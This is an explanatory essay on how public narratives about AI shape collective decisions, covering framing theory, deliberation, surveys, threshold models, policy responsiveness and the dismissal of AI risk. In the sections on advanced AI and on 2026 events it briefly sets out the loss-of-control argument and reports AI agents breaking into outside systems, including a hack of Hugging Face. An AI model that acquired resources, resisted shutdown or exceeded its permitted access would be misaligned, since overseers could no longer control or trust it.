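# Public narratives about AI and other disruptive ideas, and how they affect collective decisions

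## What public narratives are and how they enter collective decisions

A public narrative is a widely shared account of what is happening, who is causing it, where it leads and what should be done. People hold such accounts of wars, epidemics, banking crises and new technologies such as railways and nuclear reactors. They rely on these accounts most when they cannot check them against their own experience, as with artificial intelligence (AI). Many people use chatbots, but few have worked in a laboratory that trains the largest systems, and nobody has lived alongside a machine that can think better than any human.

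Some researchers, writers and campaigners claim that better public narratives about AI would lead to better collective decisions about it. They often add that dismissal and defensive hostility hinder this. Dismissal means rejecting a claim without weighing it, for instance because it sounds like science fiction. Defensive hostility is anger or contempt toward an idea or its messengers that protects a person's identity, interests or sense of control. The claim that better narratives would improve decisions is plausible but not obviously true, and part of the disagreement over it comes from people using words loosely.

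### Advanced AI and why it calls for collective decisions

Engineers train today's leading AI systems rather than programming them rule by rule. A training procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside a program until the program does well on an enormous body of examples and exercises. Engineers call the result a model. "Advanced AI" loosely refers to the most capable general-purpose models, which can write software or operate a computer through a long task, and to their successors. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Several companies say they intend to build it.

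The gravest fear is of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual argument is that training rewards conduct that looks right to the trainers, without ensuring that the system has aims they would endorse. Because money, computing power and protection from being switched off are useful for almost any aim, the argument continues, a superintelligent system with the wrong aims would have a reason to acquire them even if doing so harmed people, and the ability to do it. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) analyses a text in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, concludes that such a system could wipe out humanity either directly or as a side effect of other projects.

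The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious. It reviews the evidence under a mandate from the governments that met at a summit in Bletchley, England. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the report describes loss of control as a hypothesised risk in which one or more AI systems operate beyond anyone's control, and regaining control is expensive or impossible. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, lists economic obsolescence, the loss of civil liberties and threats to national security alongside extinction.

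If anything like this is possible, individual choices offer little protection. A person who never uses a chatbot would still share the consequences of a loss of control. Some steps may be irreversible, because anyone can keep a copy of a model's internal numbers once a developer has published them. Competition also discourages restraint. A company that delays a release to run more tests gives its rivals time, and a government that restrains its own companies worries about foreign ones. Each might prefer that everyone slow down but still be unwilling to do so alone. Laws, treaties and common standards are the usual remedies. Leaving AI to the market is a collective decision too, since a legislature could have chosen otherwise.

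### Narrative, frame, imaginary and scenario

If a company releases an AI model more capable than its last one, a press notice with the date, the price and some test scores is not yet a narrative.

Jones, McBeth and Shanahan (2022), in *A Brief Introduction to the Narrative Policy Framework*, break a policy narrative into a setting, characters, a plot that connects them, and a moral, which is usually a policy or a call to action. The standard characters are victims, villains and heroes. One person might say of the release that a few companies chasing profit have put out another system they do not understand, that each release brings them closer to one nobody can stop, and that governments must halt them first. Another might say that inventors have given every pupil a tutor and every clinic an adviser while timid officials stand in the way. The two accounts describe the same event but swap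 the heroes and villains. Either becomes a public narrative when a newspaper, a party, a profession or a large part of a nation takes it up.

To frame an issue is to make some aspects of it prominent and leave others out, so as to promote a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its causes, a moral judgement or a remedy. Much later research builds on this definition, which comes from *Framing* (Entman, 1993). Entman's example is American foreign news during the cold war, in which journalists picked out civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned them as aggressors and recommended support for the other side. A frame need not do all four of these things, and it need not have a plot. "New model raises security worries" and "New model puts company ahead of rivals" are two frames for the same release.

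Entman's cold war example already contains most of a narrative, which shows how easily frames and narratives can be confused. *Bounded Stories* (Shanahan, Raile and colleagues, 2018) proposes treating the frame as the category in which someone places an issue and the narrative as the story told within it. Narratives within the same frame can then have opposite morals. For example, people who frame same-sex marriage as a question of morality may oppose it on religious grounds or support it by appeal to the golden rule. In 26 interviews with people who make decisions about floodplains in Montana, the researchers also found that one person may hold several narratives at once. The sample is small and the subject is local, but the finding is a reason to be wary of sorting the public into groups with one narrative each.

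A sociotechnical imaginary is a shared vision, backed by institutions, of a desirable or feared future reached through technology. *Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) introduced the term in a comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. The American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that could get out of control and had to be contained. The South Korean state pursued "atoms for development" and built that vision into its scientific and political practice. Jasanoff and Kim use this difference to explain why the two countries responded so differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. In an imaginary about AI, people might see the release of a new model as a step toward a prosperous, automated nation. The government might already have a ministry, a budget line and a school curriculum for that future, even if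 officials never describe it explicitly.

*The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, distinguishes imaginaries from frames. Imaginaries are less explicit, less tied to one issue and less directed at a particular goal, and they often go together with the use of state power. In *Shaping the future*, Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne note that the first version of the concept, from 2009, centred on nationhood and that Jasanoff offered a more comprehensive account in 2015. Writers on AI have broadened the concept further. Oldenburg and Papyshev call imaginaries "rhetorical frames", although the Harvard programme treats the two as different, and they apply the term to an investor's manifesto. On the stricter usage, most stories about AI are public narratives, and only a few have the institutional backing to count as imaginaries. National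 AI strategies are better candidates. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a study of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany in which all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive.

A scenario is a detailed description of a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to some situation. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn did much to popularise the method. In *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn (1967) argued that it makes analysts work through details they would otherwise skip and find the points where a choice would change what happens next. He insisted that it is not a device for prediction. One scenario for the AI model might be that the company uses it to speed up its own research, a foreign rival steals a copy by summer, and in the autumn the government must decide whether to take over the laboratory. The writer of such a scenario need not believe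 that it will happen. Kahn also recognised that scenarios may help little or not at all with the possibilities they leave out. A scenario can become a public narrative if readers take it for a forecast and repeat it as one.

### Deliberation, and where narratives come into it

Deliberation is collective reasoning in which people weigh evidence and arguments and may change their minds before deciding. In *Deliberation and Development* (2015), the political theorist Jane Mansbridge describes it as one of three ways democracies decide, along with voting and bargaining. Members of a parliament vote on an AI bill when they raise their hands for or against it, bargain when they offer support for one clause in return for support on another, and deliberate when they ask each other what the bill would do and whether that is desirable.

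*Deliberative Democracy* (Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues, 2018) defines deliberation minimally so that bad deliberation still counts as deliberation. Good deliberation also requires that those with a stake in the matter have a voice, that nobody prevails through threats or force, and that participants respect each other. In practice, respect means listening actively and trying to understand what speakers mean, which almost by definition rules out dismissive, demeaning or defensively hostile responses. Gutmann and Thompson, in *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, add that participants should offer reasons that free and equal persons seeking fair terms of cooperation could accept.

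In good deliberation, people listen to each other's claims, weigh the reasons for them, and can disagree without being excluded. They don't have to end up agreeing. Early theorists made consensus the goal, but many later ones accept that when interests really conflict, it is enough to understand the conflict better and settle it by a fair compromise or a vote. Bächtiger and colleagues also grant that no actual assembly fully meets these ideals, and that long discussion has drawbacks when a matter is urgent. This second point is somewhat relevant to AI, since people who expect superintelligence within a few years may think there is no time for long discussion.

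Many theorists of deliberation now count storytelling and personal testimony as legitimate contributions alongside formal argument, partly because people with less schooling or status may find these easier to use. A nurse who describes how a faulty diagnostic program harmed one patient gives others a consideration to weigh.

Before a debate begins, narratives and frames already limit which options seem worth discussing. Entman describes the American debate before the Gulf War of 1991. Political elites tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so news coverage offered two remedies: war now, or sanctions now and probably war later. Journalists did not treat other views as newsworthy, few people adopted those views, and politicians felt no pressure to consider them. People argued vigorously about the two remedies. The example does not show whether a wider debate would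 have changed the decision.

### Stories about intelligent machines

Stories about artificial beings are far older than AI. In the *Iliad*, the smith-god Hephaestus has golden maidservants who can think and speak, and later Greek poets told of Talos, a bronze giant who guarded Crete. In Jewish legend, a rabbi brings a clay figure, the golem, to life as a servant or protector, and in some versions it runs out of control. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is about what a maker owes his creation. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a society has destroyed its machines for fear that they would evolve to surpass their owners. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour, and its robots rise up and kill nearly everyone.

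Scientists took up the theme as soon as there were computers. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said he expected machines to take control eventually and referred his listeners to Butler. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which each machine designs a better one, and then advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), whose computer kills most of the crew. *The Terminator* followed in 1984. Oldenburg and Papyshev trace the idea that machine superiority is unavoidable from Good and the computer scientist John McCarthy, through the futurist Ray Kurzweil, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work of 2014. There is also a tradition of friendly machines, from the Japanese comic hero Astro Boy to the android Data in *Star Trek*. So AI arrives "pre-loaded with meaning", in the words of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which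 studied these portrayals with the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences.

### The main narratives of 2026

In the **catastrophe** narrative, companies are building minds that they can neither understand nor reliably control. If one of them succeeds before anyone has solved that problem, everyone may die, and there will be no second attempt. Governments should therefore act together to stop them while they still can. MIRI holds the starkest version and wants an international "off switch" for AI development. Milder versions have spread well beyond specialists. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the AI pioneer Hinton, the Duke and Duchess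 of Sussex and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* describes the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, though the centre campaigns on the same side.

The **acceleration** narrative holds that growth has lifted people out of poverty and disease, and that technology is the only source of growth without a limit. On this view, AI multiplies intelligence, so every year of delay means deaths that AI could have prevented. Proponents see the danger in stagnation and in regulators who mistake old horror stories for evidence. The best-known statement of this narrative is the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023. Andreessen writes, "We believe everything good is downstream of growth," and describes markets as the way societies take care of strangers.

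In the **race with China** narrative, whoever leads in AI will lead in military and economic power. If the United States holds back, the technology will arrive anyway, on terms set by an authoritarian government. The United States should therefore build data centres and power plants quickly, keep the best chips from China and avoid rules that slow its companies down. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In a Chinese counterpart, a jealous power is trying to hold back China's development, and China should respond by becoming self-reliant.

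**Present-day harm.** AI is already hurting people. Police and employers use it for surveillance, automated decisions repeat racial bias, and badly paid workers label the data. Talk of future superintelligence draws attention away from these people and makes AI companies look better by exaggerating what they sell. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a leading proponent of this view, wants marginalized communities to help design technology and to be free to refuse harmful systems, even ones that work.

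**AI as an ordinary technology.** *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI is important in the way that electricity and the internet are. A new model may appear overnight, but hospitals, courts and factories take decades to reorganise around an invention, which leaves time to notice and correct faults. On this view, people will stay in charge, and the sensible course is to strengthen institutions and regulate particular uses.

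Other researchers classify AI narratives differently. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, cite an earlier list of four: existential risk, accelerationism, immediate societal risks and a balanced view. They interviewed 57 AI professionals and used computer analysis to study about 370,000 newspaper articles and 1.4 million Twitter posts. They found three debates that cut across such lists, about how developers make AI, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow it down or speed it up. The texts end in mid-2024 and the interviewees were English speakers recruited through LinkedIn, so the study covers only one part of the discussion at an earlier date.

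Oldenburg and Papyshev object that the narratives of catastrophe, acceleration and present-day harm all treat the course of AI as fixed, and so narrow the choices people consider. This objection fits Andreessen better than it fits MIRI or DAIR. MIRI asks for a halt, which would make no sense if nothing could stop AI, and Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves say DAIR sees AI as something people can reshape or reject. Many people also mix the narratives. For example, an official may sincerely fear losing control of AI and still cite China as the reason not to slow down.

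## The argument that narratives shape collective decisions

The case for better public narratives about AI rests on four premises:

1. People judge unprecedented technologies through stories, because they have no experience to judge by.
2. Those judgments affect what governments and companies do.
3. The dominant stories mislead.
4. Someone can identify better stories and spread them.

All four premises have to be roughly true for the conclusion to follow. If politicians ignored the public, for example, public beliefs would have little effect on policy. There is decent evidence that stories influence people and that opinion sometimes influences policy, but much less that anyone can pick out the better story and get others to adopt it.

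### Judging AI by stories

The Royal Society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence set out a standard version of the argument in *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a review published in November 2018. It draws on four workshops held in Cambridge and London between May 2017 and May 2018, attended by more than 150 people, including AI researchers, literary scholars, journalists and politicians. The participants reasoned that most people know little about how AI works and so form their expectations from the applications they have used and from prevalent stories about the future. The review reports the views of invited experts and does not claim to be systematic, so it is more useful for explaining the premise than for proving it.

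Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, two of whom were members of the same project, later surveyed 1,078 people from an online panel for *Scary Robots* and weighted the answers to represent the UK population. About 85% had heard of AI, and only they answered the later questions. When asked how they would describe AI to a friend, 622 people replied. Of these, 42% mentioned computers doing something like thinking, learning or deciding, and 25% mentioned robots. Nearly 8% expressed anxiety instead of explaining AI, often in a single word such as "creepy".

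The researchers then presented eight short narratives, in random order and without labelling them as good or bad. Four described hopes, and the other four described the fear that each hope might turn into.

| Narrative | What AI might do | Had heard it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | Make daily life easier by doing more tasks | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
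| Obsolescence | Replace the need for humans in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Dominance | Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising | Let computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |
| Gratification | Become the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation | Please people so well that they prefer it to human company | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
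| Immortality | Transform medicine so that people could live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | Enhance bodies until people are more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |

Respondents rated their feelings and expectations on ten-point scales, and the percentages count only the three points at either end. Only the ease and immortality narratives excited more people than they worried. The obsolescence and alienation narratives mistakenly overlapped because both mentioned relationships, which makes their results hard to tell apart.

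The survey gives the premise only partial support. More people thought smarter weapons likely (42%) than had ever heard that narrative (30%), so they must have been drawing on something else, perhaps general knowledge of how armies use inventions. The perfect friend sounds wholly pleasant in the researchers' wording, yet it worried nearly three times as many people as it excited, so respondents evidently considered more than the story they were given. British tabloids often illustrate articles about AI with the robot from *The Terminator*, and Cave and colleagues expected people with lower incomes and less education to have met that story often. But a smaller share of them had heard of the uprising narrative than of other respondents (39% against 47%). Only 14 respondents mentioned fiction, which is weak evidence either way because people often can't say where they got an idea.

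Both works are now dated. The Royal Society's *AI narratives* web page carries a notice that it is archived and may not represent the society's latest thinking, and the survey, published in 2019, predates capable chatbots. Alarm remains common. In September 2026, 73% of Americans in a Quinnipiac University poll were concerned that future AI could threaten humanity's existence, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). In October, 64% said AI was developing too fast, according to Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The countries and questions differ, so these figures don't form a trend with the British ones.

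Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that even the heaviest AI users want more regulation. Their daily use of chatbots, however, gives them no experience of superintelligence.

People also use shortcuts other than stories to form opinions. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023. They used a Bayesian network, which maps how answers depend statistically on one another. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on whether people thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate, and on their political leanings. The link with adequacy is almost circular, since people who think the rules are too weak presumably want rules. The political link is more informative, because a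 voter who has no view about AI can adopt a party's view.

### From stories to policy

Stories can affect decisions by changing which issues people think about, even if they don't change anyone's opinion of AI. Political scientists call this agenda setting. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most in the 1968 presidential campaign. They compared the answers with the issues that the news media emphasised, and found a correlation of about 0.97. This could be because journalists cover what voters already care about. But in a 1982 study, Shanto Iyengar and colleagues added stories about a particular problem to television bulletins, and people who watched them for a week generally came to think that problem more important.

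Stories can also create common knowledge. Something is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose a hundred officials each worry about AI but keep quiet because each expects the others to laugh. If a newspaper reports that most of them are worried, they learn that they would have company if they spoke, and that their colleagues have learned this too, even though they learn nothing about AI itself.

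This matters because many people will act only if enough others do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might break out. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before they join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, and the person with threshold 1 joins. There are now two rioters, enough for the person with threshold 2 to join, and the process continues until all 100 are rioting.

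If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in one case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the other, although the two crowds are almost identical.

Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share who are acting at time t. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops at the first point where F(r) = r. The riot is not an unusual case. If thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, the rule gives about four rioters out of 100 when the standard deviation is 12, and nearly 100 when it is 13.

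Common knowledge could restart the riot that stalled. Two people in that crowd have a threshold of 2, so each would join the window-breaker if the other did. If they talk and each learns that the other is willing, both join. That makes three rioters, so the person with a threshold of 3 joins, then the person with a threshold of 4, and so on. Nobody's preferences have changed. A public narrative might work the same way on legislators who would support a law on AI but don't want to be among the first.

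The model has limits as a guide to politics. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that if individuals behave a little randomly, small gaps in the thresholds matter less, and the outcome becomes easier to predict. Their work retains the point that a group can be enthusiastic without acting. If everyone is keen but no one will go first, no one acts, while everyone acts in the less enthusiastic group with thresholds from 0 to 99. Granovetter also took people's preferences as given, so the model doesn't explain how a story changes them.

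#### Does public opinion move policy?

In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro examined 357 substantial shifts in American public opinion between 1935 and 1979. Where policy changed afterwards, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time. This fits the idea that politicians follow the public, though politicians sometimes lead opinion too.

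Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a bleaker result in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They compared what average citizens, affluent citizens and organised interest groups wanted on 1,779 proposed policy changes from surveys between 1981 and 2002. Once they accounted for the affluent and the interest groups, the preferences of average citizens had almost no effect on whether a change was adopted. Even when about 80% of the public wanted a change, the government adopted it within four years only about 43% of the time.

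Critics replied that average and affluent Americans usually want the same things, which makes it hard to separate their influence. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that the two groups agreed on about nine in ten of these proposals. When they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time. The dispute about who has influence is unresolved, but both sides' data show that majority support does not guarantee a law.

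AI policy in 2026 fits that pattern. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91% of Americans thought it important to establish guardrails for AI, and 81% put safety before innovation. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), most voters thought the administration and Congress were not taking the risks seriously enough.

Yet *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those 11 bills had reached the floor of the House of Representatives by mid-September. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). News From The States judged in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) that the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a relatively toothless one on electricity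 costs. Meanwhile, President Trump agreed voluntary measures with the heads of AI companies. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents said they did not trust these company heads.

By 4 December there were three serious bills on the most capable AI models, and none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would bring a new regulator in the Commerce Department, official evaluations, and power for the government to block dangerous models. The strictest, the SAFE AI Act, had one Republican backer, and most of its provisions would take 18 months to come into force.

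It is too early to call this a defeat for public opinion. Gilens and Page allowed four years for a proposal to become policy, and McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, reported that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate but might not act quickly. The proposals have also become much stronger. None of the three bills would override stricter state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The White House has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December. So public concern may already have affected what politicians propose, and perhaps what officials demand of companies, though it has not yet produced a statute.

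The polls themselves may partly explain why laws lag behind public support for AI safety. People can want a safety law without letting it decide their vote, and Navigator Research found that Americans still rank AI below inflation and the economy. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% also thought it was important to stay ahead of China. Claims Journal points out that nobody knows how the respondents would rank that aim against safety, but a legislator who opposes the bills can cite the 69% figure.

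Companies responded faster than Congress did. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and OpenAI then made a similar pledge and paused training of its most capable models. A narrative about catastrophe may have contributed, since a researcher's warning had just gone viral. But the companies had also disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside systems during testing. Lau and colleagues report both developments, but we cannot tell from the sequence how much of the response was due to the story and how much to the incidents.

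Officials can also absorb stories themselves, without any pressure from voters. The Royal Society thought misleading narratives could reach policy in two ways, through officials who absorb them and through politicians who respond to what resonates with the public. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite an argument by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach that national visions of AI become self-reinforcing, because people expect results once governments have made promises and invested money. If they are right, a story that persuaded a finance ministry in 2018 could still affect budgets after the public had lost interest in it.

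### Whether the dominant stories mislead

The Royal Society made three complaints about AI stories in the English-speaking West. They usually give AI a humanlike body, they tend toward utopian or dystopian extremes, and they come from too narrow a range of authors. The Society feared that excessive hopes would inflate a bubble and that false fears would lead to stifling rules, or draw attention away from problems such as biased decisions and unreliable digital infrastructure.

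The complaint that stories about AI focus too much on robot bodies has held up. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's software agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anyone who had learned from films to expect danger from robot soldiers would not have been watching for software.

The review's complaint about extreme narratives has held up poorly since 2018. The review said that many narratives dealt with matters "decades if not centuries away" from technological reality, and that humanlike AI might never be possible. Eight years later, agents were breaking into other organisations' computers and the head of a leading AI company was promising to slow down. This doesn't show that the catastrophe narrative is right. But calling a story about the future misleading is also a forecast, and it can be wrong. If communicators in 2018 had succeeded in steering the public away from stories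 about losing control of machines, people would have been less prepared for the debate of 2026.

It is also not certain which stories dominate. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, sampled 300,000 words about AI from political leaders, civil servants, companies, advocates, academics and the public in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Almost all of the sample framed AI as a race, a journey, a war or a building project. The analysis is not neutral, since Stone wants to help advocates of safer and fairer AI, who Stone says are losing the "framing war" to industry. But if it is even roughly right, replacing the Terminator in newspaper illustrations would have little effect on policy, because policymakers mostly describe AI in other terms.

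A race narrative misleads in a different way from a story about killer robots. Its facts may be correct, since American and Chinese companies do compete, but it adds a finish line and a prize for whoever gets there first, and neither is established. If the main danger is losing control of AI, the winner might be no safer than the loser.

Some stories describe a technology poorly but still give a fair picture of what worries people about it. The Royal Society's workshop on genetically modified crops concluded that they had become a "lightning rod" for concerns about globalisation and corporate power, which could draw debate away from the crops' actual risks and benefits. That warning is reasonable, but a society also has to decide who controls a technology and who profits from it. A story about AI could rest on shaky science and still identify a real problem with who controls the technology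 or who profits from it.

So the premise is true of many details and some assumptions. It is unsettled on the largest question, whether advanced AI could escape human control, because experts disagree about that.

### What "better" means

People who call for better narratives may mean any of three things. A narrative is more *accurate* if its factual claims are true and its forecasts carry the right degree of confidence. It is more *useful for deliberation* if it helps people compare options, see who would gain or lose, and notice what remains uncertain. It is more *persuasive* if more people believe it or act on it. The Royal Society hoped for narratives both compelling and faithful to the science, but these qualities often conflict.

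Nuclear power is a good example. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, promised electricity "too cheap to meter". The promise was attractive but false, and people were still citing it decades later as an example of hype. The mushroom cloud was an equally powerful image, but it was misleading about power stations, which cannot explode like atomic bombs. Yet some participants in the Royal Society's workshops thought that fear of nuclear technology had helped make safety part of the industry's culture. If they were right, someone in the 1950s who wanted safe reactors might have had a reason to keep using the image despite its inaccuracy. Neither the promise nor the image was much use for deciding whether to build a particular reactor. For that, people needed duller but more accurate estimates of cost, accident risk and the alternatives.

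Even accuracy and usefulness can conflict when an audience understands words differently from the people who chose them. The same review notes that terms such as "low confidence" and "uncertainty" mean different things in different communities. When a climate scientist uses them to grade evidence, a listener may conclude that scientists don't know what they are talking about.

For collective decisions, usefulness for deliberation is the most sensible test, with accuracy as a condition. Persuasiveness alone recommends nothing, because a persuasive story can carry people toward a bad decision as easily as a good one. The review's lessons from nuclear power and climate change suggest what to look for:

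- It separates what people know from what they are guessing.
- It describes more than one possible future and the choices that lead to each.
- It makes clear who benefits and who bears the risk.

Several modest scenarios may do better on this test than one gripping narrative. An account of the race with China could pass if it also explained what would happen under an agreement, how each side might check the other's compliance, and what harm would result if the agreement failed.

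Spreading such accounts is harder than describing them. The Royal Society observed that stories need conflict, which makes a disaster easier to write than a future in which things go well. Film studios prefer projects that resemble past successes, and journalists short of time use stock images. A surprise hit can change what studios will pay for, but nobody can produce one on demand. *AI narratives*, the University of Cambridge's own account of the project's influence, lists media appearances and work with Boeing and UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency. It also reports that the project alerted policymakers to the influence of narratives, but does not identify any decision that changed as a result.

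### Three objections

The objection that events drive opinion and stories follow has considerable merit. Accidents at Windscale, Chernobyl and Fukushima drew more attention to nuclear safety than most films could. Claims Journal attributes the recent fear of catastrophic AI partly to security breaches such as the Hugging Face hack. The share of Americans who would oppose a data centre in their community rose from 65% in March 2026 to 72% in September. Electricity prices were surging at the time, which people could see from their bills without any narrative, and many blamed data centres.

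But people still have to decide what an event means. The Hugging Face hack could be seen as evidence of careless engineering, a reason to invest in cyberdefence, or a first sign of machines beyond human control, and each interpretation would support a different law. Jasanoff and Kim's comparison of the United States and South Korea showed that two countries can respond very differently to the same nuclear accidents. Events probably have more influence on when people pay attention, while the stories already in circulation have more influence on what they then ask for. If so, people campaigning to improve public narratives should expect little effect in years without a major incident, and should have their work ready before the next one.

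Offering a story is different from controlling which stories people hear. The Royal Society shared some of the worry that shaping narratives is propaganda, and concluded that attempting to control public narratives is "neither achievable nor desirable". Propaganda typically hides who is behind it, suppresses its rivals, or relies on people not examining its claims. An account does none of these things if it is open about its sponsor and sets out its evidence and its opponents' best reply.

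The objection still applies to much actual practice. Campaigners who choose a frame because it tests well in focus groups, and would drop it if it tested badly, are treating their audience as something to move. They can't defend this by pointing out that industry also frames AI deliberately. One practical check is whether the campaigners would be comfortable with the audience reading their strategy memo.

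**No one is entitled to say which story is better.** This objection goes too far on matters of fact. Anyone can point out that the agents in the Hugging Face case had no bodies, and others can check the claim. Forecasts are harder to judge, as the review of 2018 shows, and a group of distinguished experts can be confidently wrong about them. Experts have no special authority on what a society should want from AI.

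This is a strong reason against promoting one official narrative, but a weaker one against the Royal Society's recommendation to widen the choice through more varied authors and more public dialogue. The public seems to want to take part. In the British survey, 62% of respondents did not feel able to influence how AI develops. When the researchers asked why, about 30% said that nobody sought their views, and one wrote, "Who is going to ask me?" Gold (2026) reported in *The public wants a say in AI development* that American voters were asking for a say by September 2026. Citizens' assemblies are one way to give voters that say, and they leave participants to judge which narrative is better.

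## Dismissal as science fiction

An assembly can judge between narratives only if its members are willing to consider them. Reporters laughed at the catastrophe narrative during a White House press briefing on 30 March 2023. The day before, *Time* had published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, predicting that everyone on Earth would die if companies kept building ever more powerful AI. Peter Doocy of Fox News read out the prediction and asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether she agreed that it did not sound good. Jean-Pierre joked about Doocy's delivery, then described the administration's existing work on AI risks.

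The laughter is ambiguous, since Doocy's deadpan delivery was funny, but nobody discussed Yudkowsky's reasons. Two months later, several hundred researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When asked about the statement, Jean-Pierre answered soberly that AI was one of the most powerful technologies of the time and that the country had to mitigate its risks before it could seize the opportunities. She did not say whether President Biden shared the fear of extinction. Yudkowsky has not softened his prediction. In 2025, he and Nate Soares published it at book length as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

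### How the dismissal works

The crudest form of dismissal is based on a claim's resemblance to fiction rather than on any fact about AI. Someone hears that machines might escape human control, thinks of *The Terminator*, and concludes that the claim is fiction too.

Yudkowsky described a broader habit, the absurdity heuristic, in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007). People tend to judge an outcome improbable if it looks untypical of the situation that would produce it. This rule of thumb is quick and usually right. People can reject, without investigating, a claim that a neighbour's dog has learned to drive. But a rising balloon looks absurd to someone who knows only that things fall. Someone who knows why they fall can calculate that helium will lift it, and that calculation should override the heuristic. The heuristic also fails over periods in which ordinary life changes a great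 deal, such as fifty years of new technology.

Yudkowsky accepts that some things are impossible. Many events of the twentieth century would have seemed absurd in the nineteenth, but none of them broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists already knew in 1850. So it makes sense to ask whether an absurd-sounding claim conflicts with a well-tested law or only with what people are used to. A machine that outthinks people would break no known law, though this doesn't show whether engineers will build one soon.

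People also expect the future to resemble their own lifetimes. The geographer Robert Kates found in 1962 that people living on American floodplains tended not to worry about losses greater than those from the floods they remembered. Something similar may be happening with AI. YouGov (2026) asked each of 1,099 American adults in the spring how AI compared with professionals at a random selection of tasks, and how it would compare in ten years.

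| Task | AI is better than professionals now | AI will be better in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |

Respondents expected almost no change outside medicine and driving. Some may have had reasons to think progress would stall, and about a fifth answered "not sure" to a typical item. Still, a decade earlier no AI system could have held a conversation of any length, so a forecast of almost no change needs an argument, and most respondents probably didn't have one.

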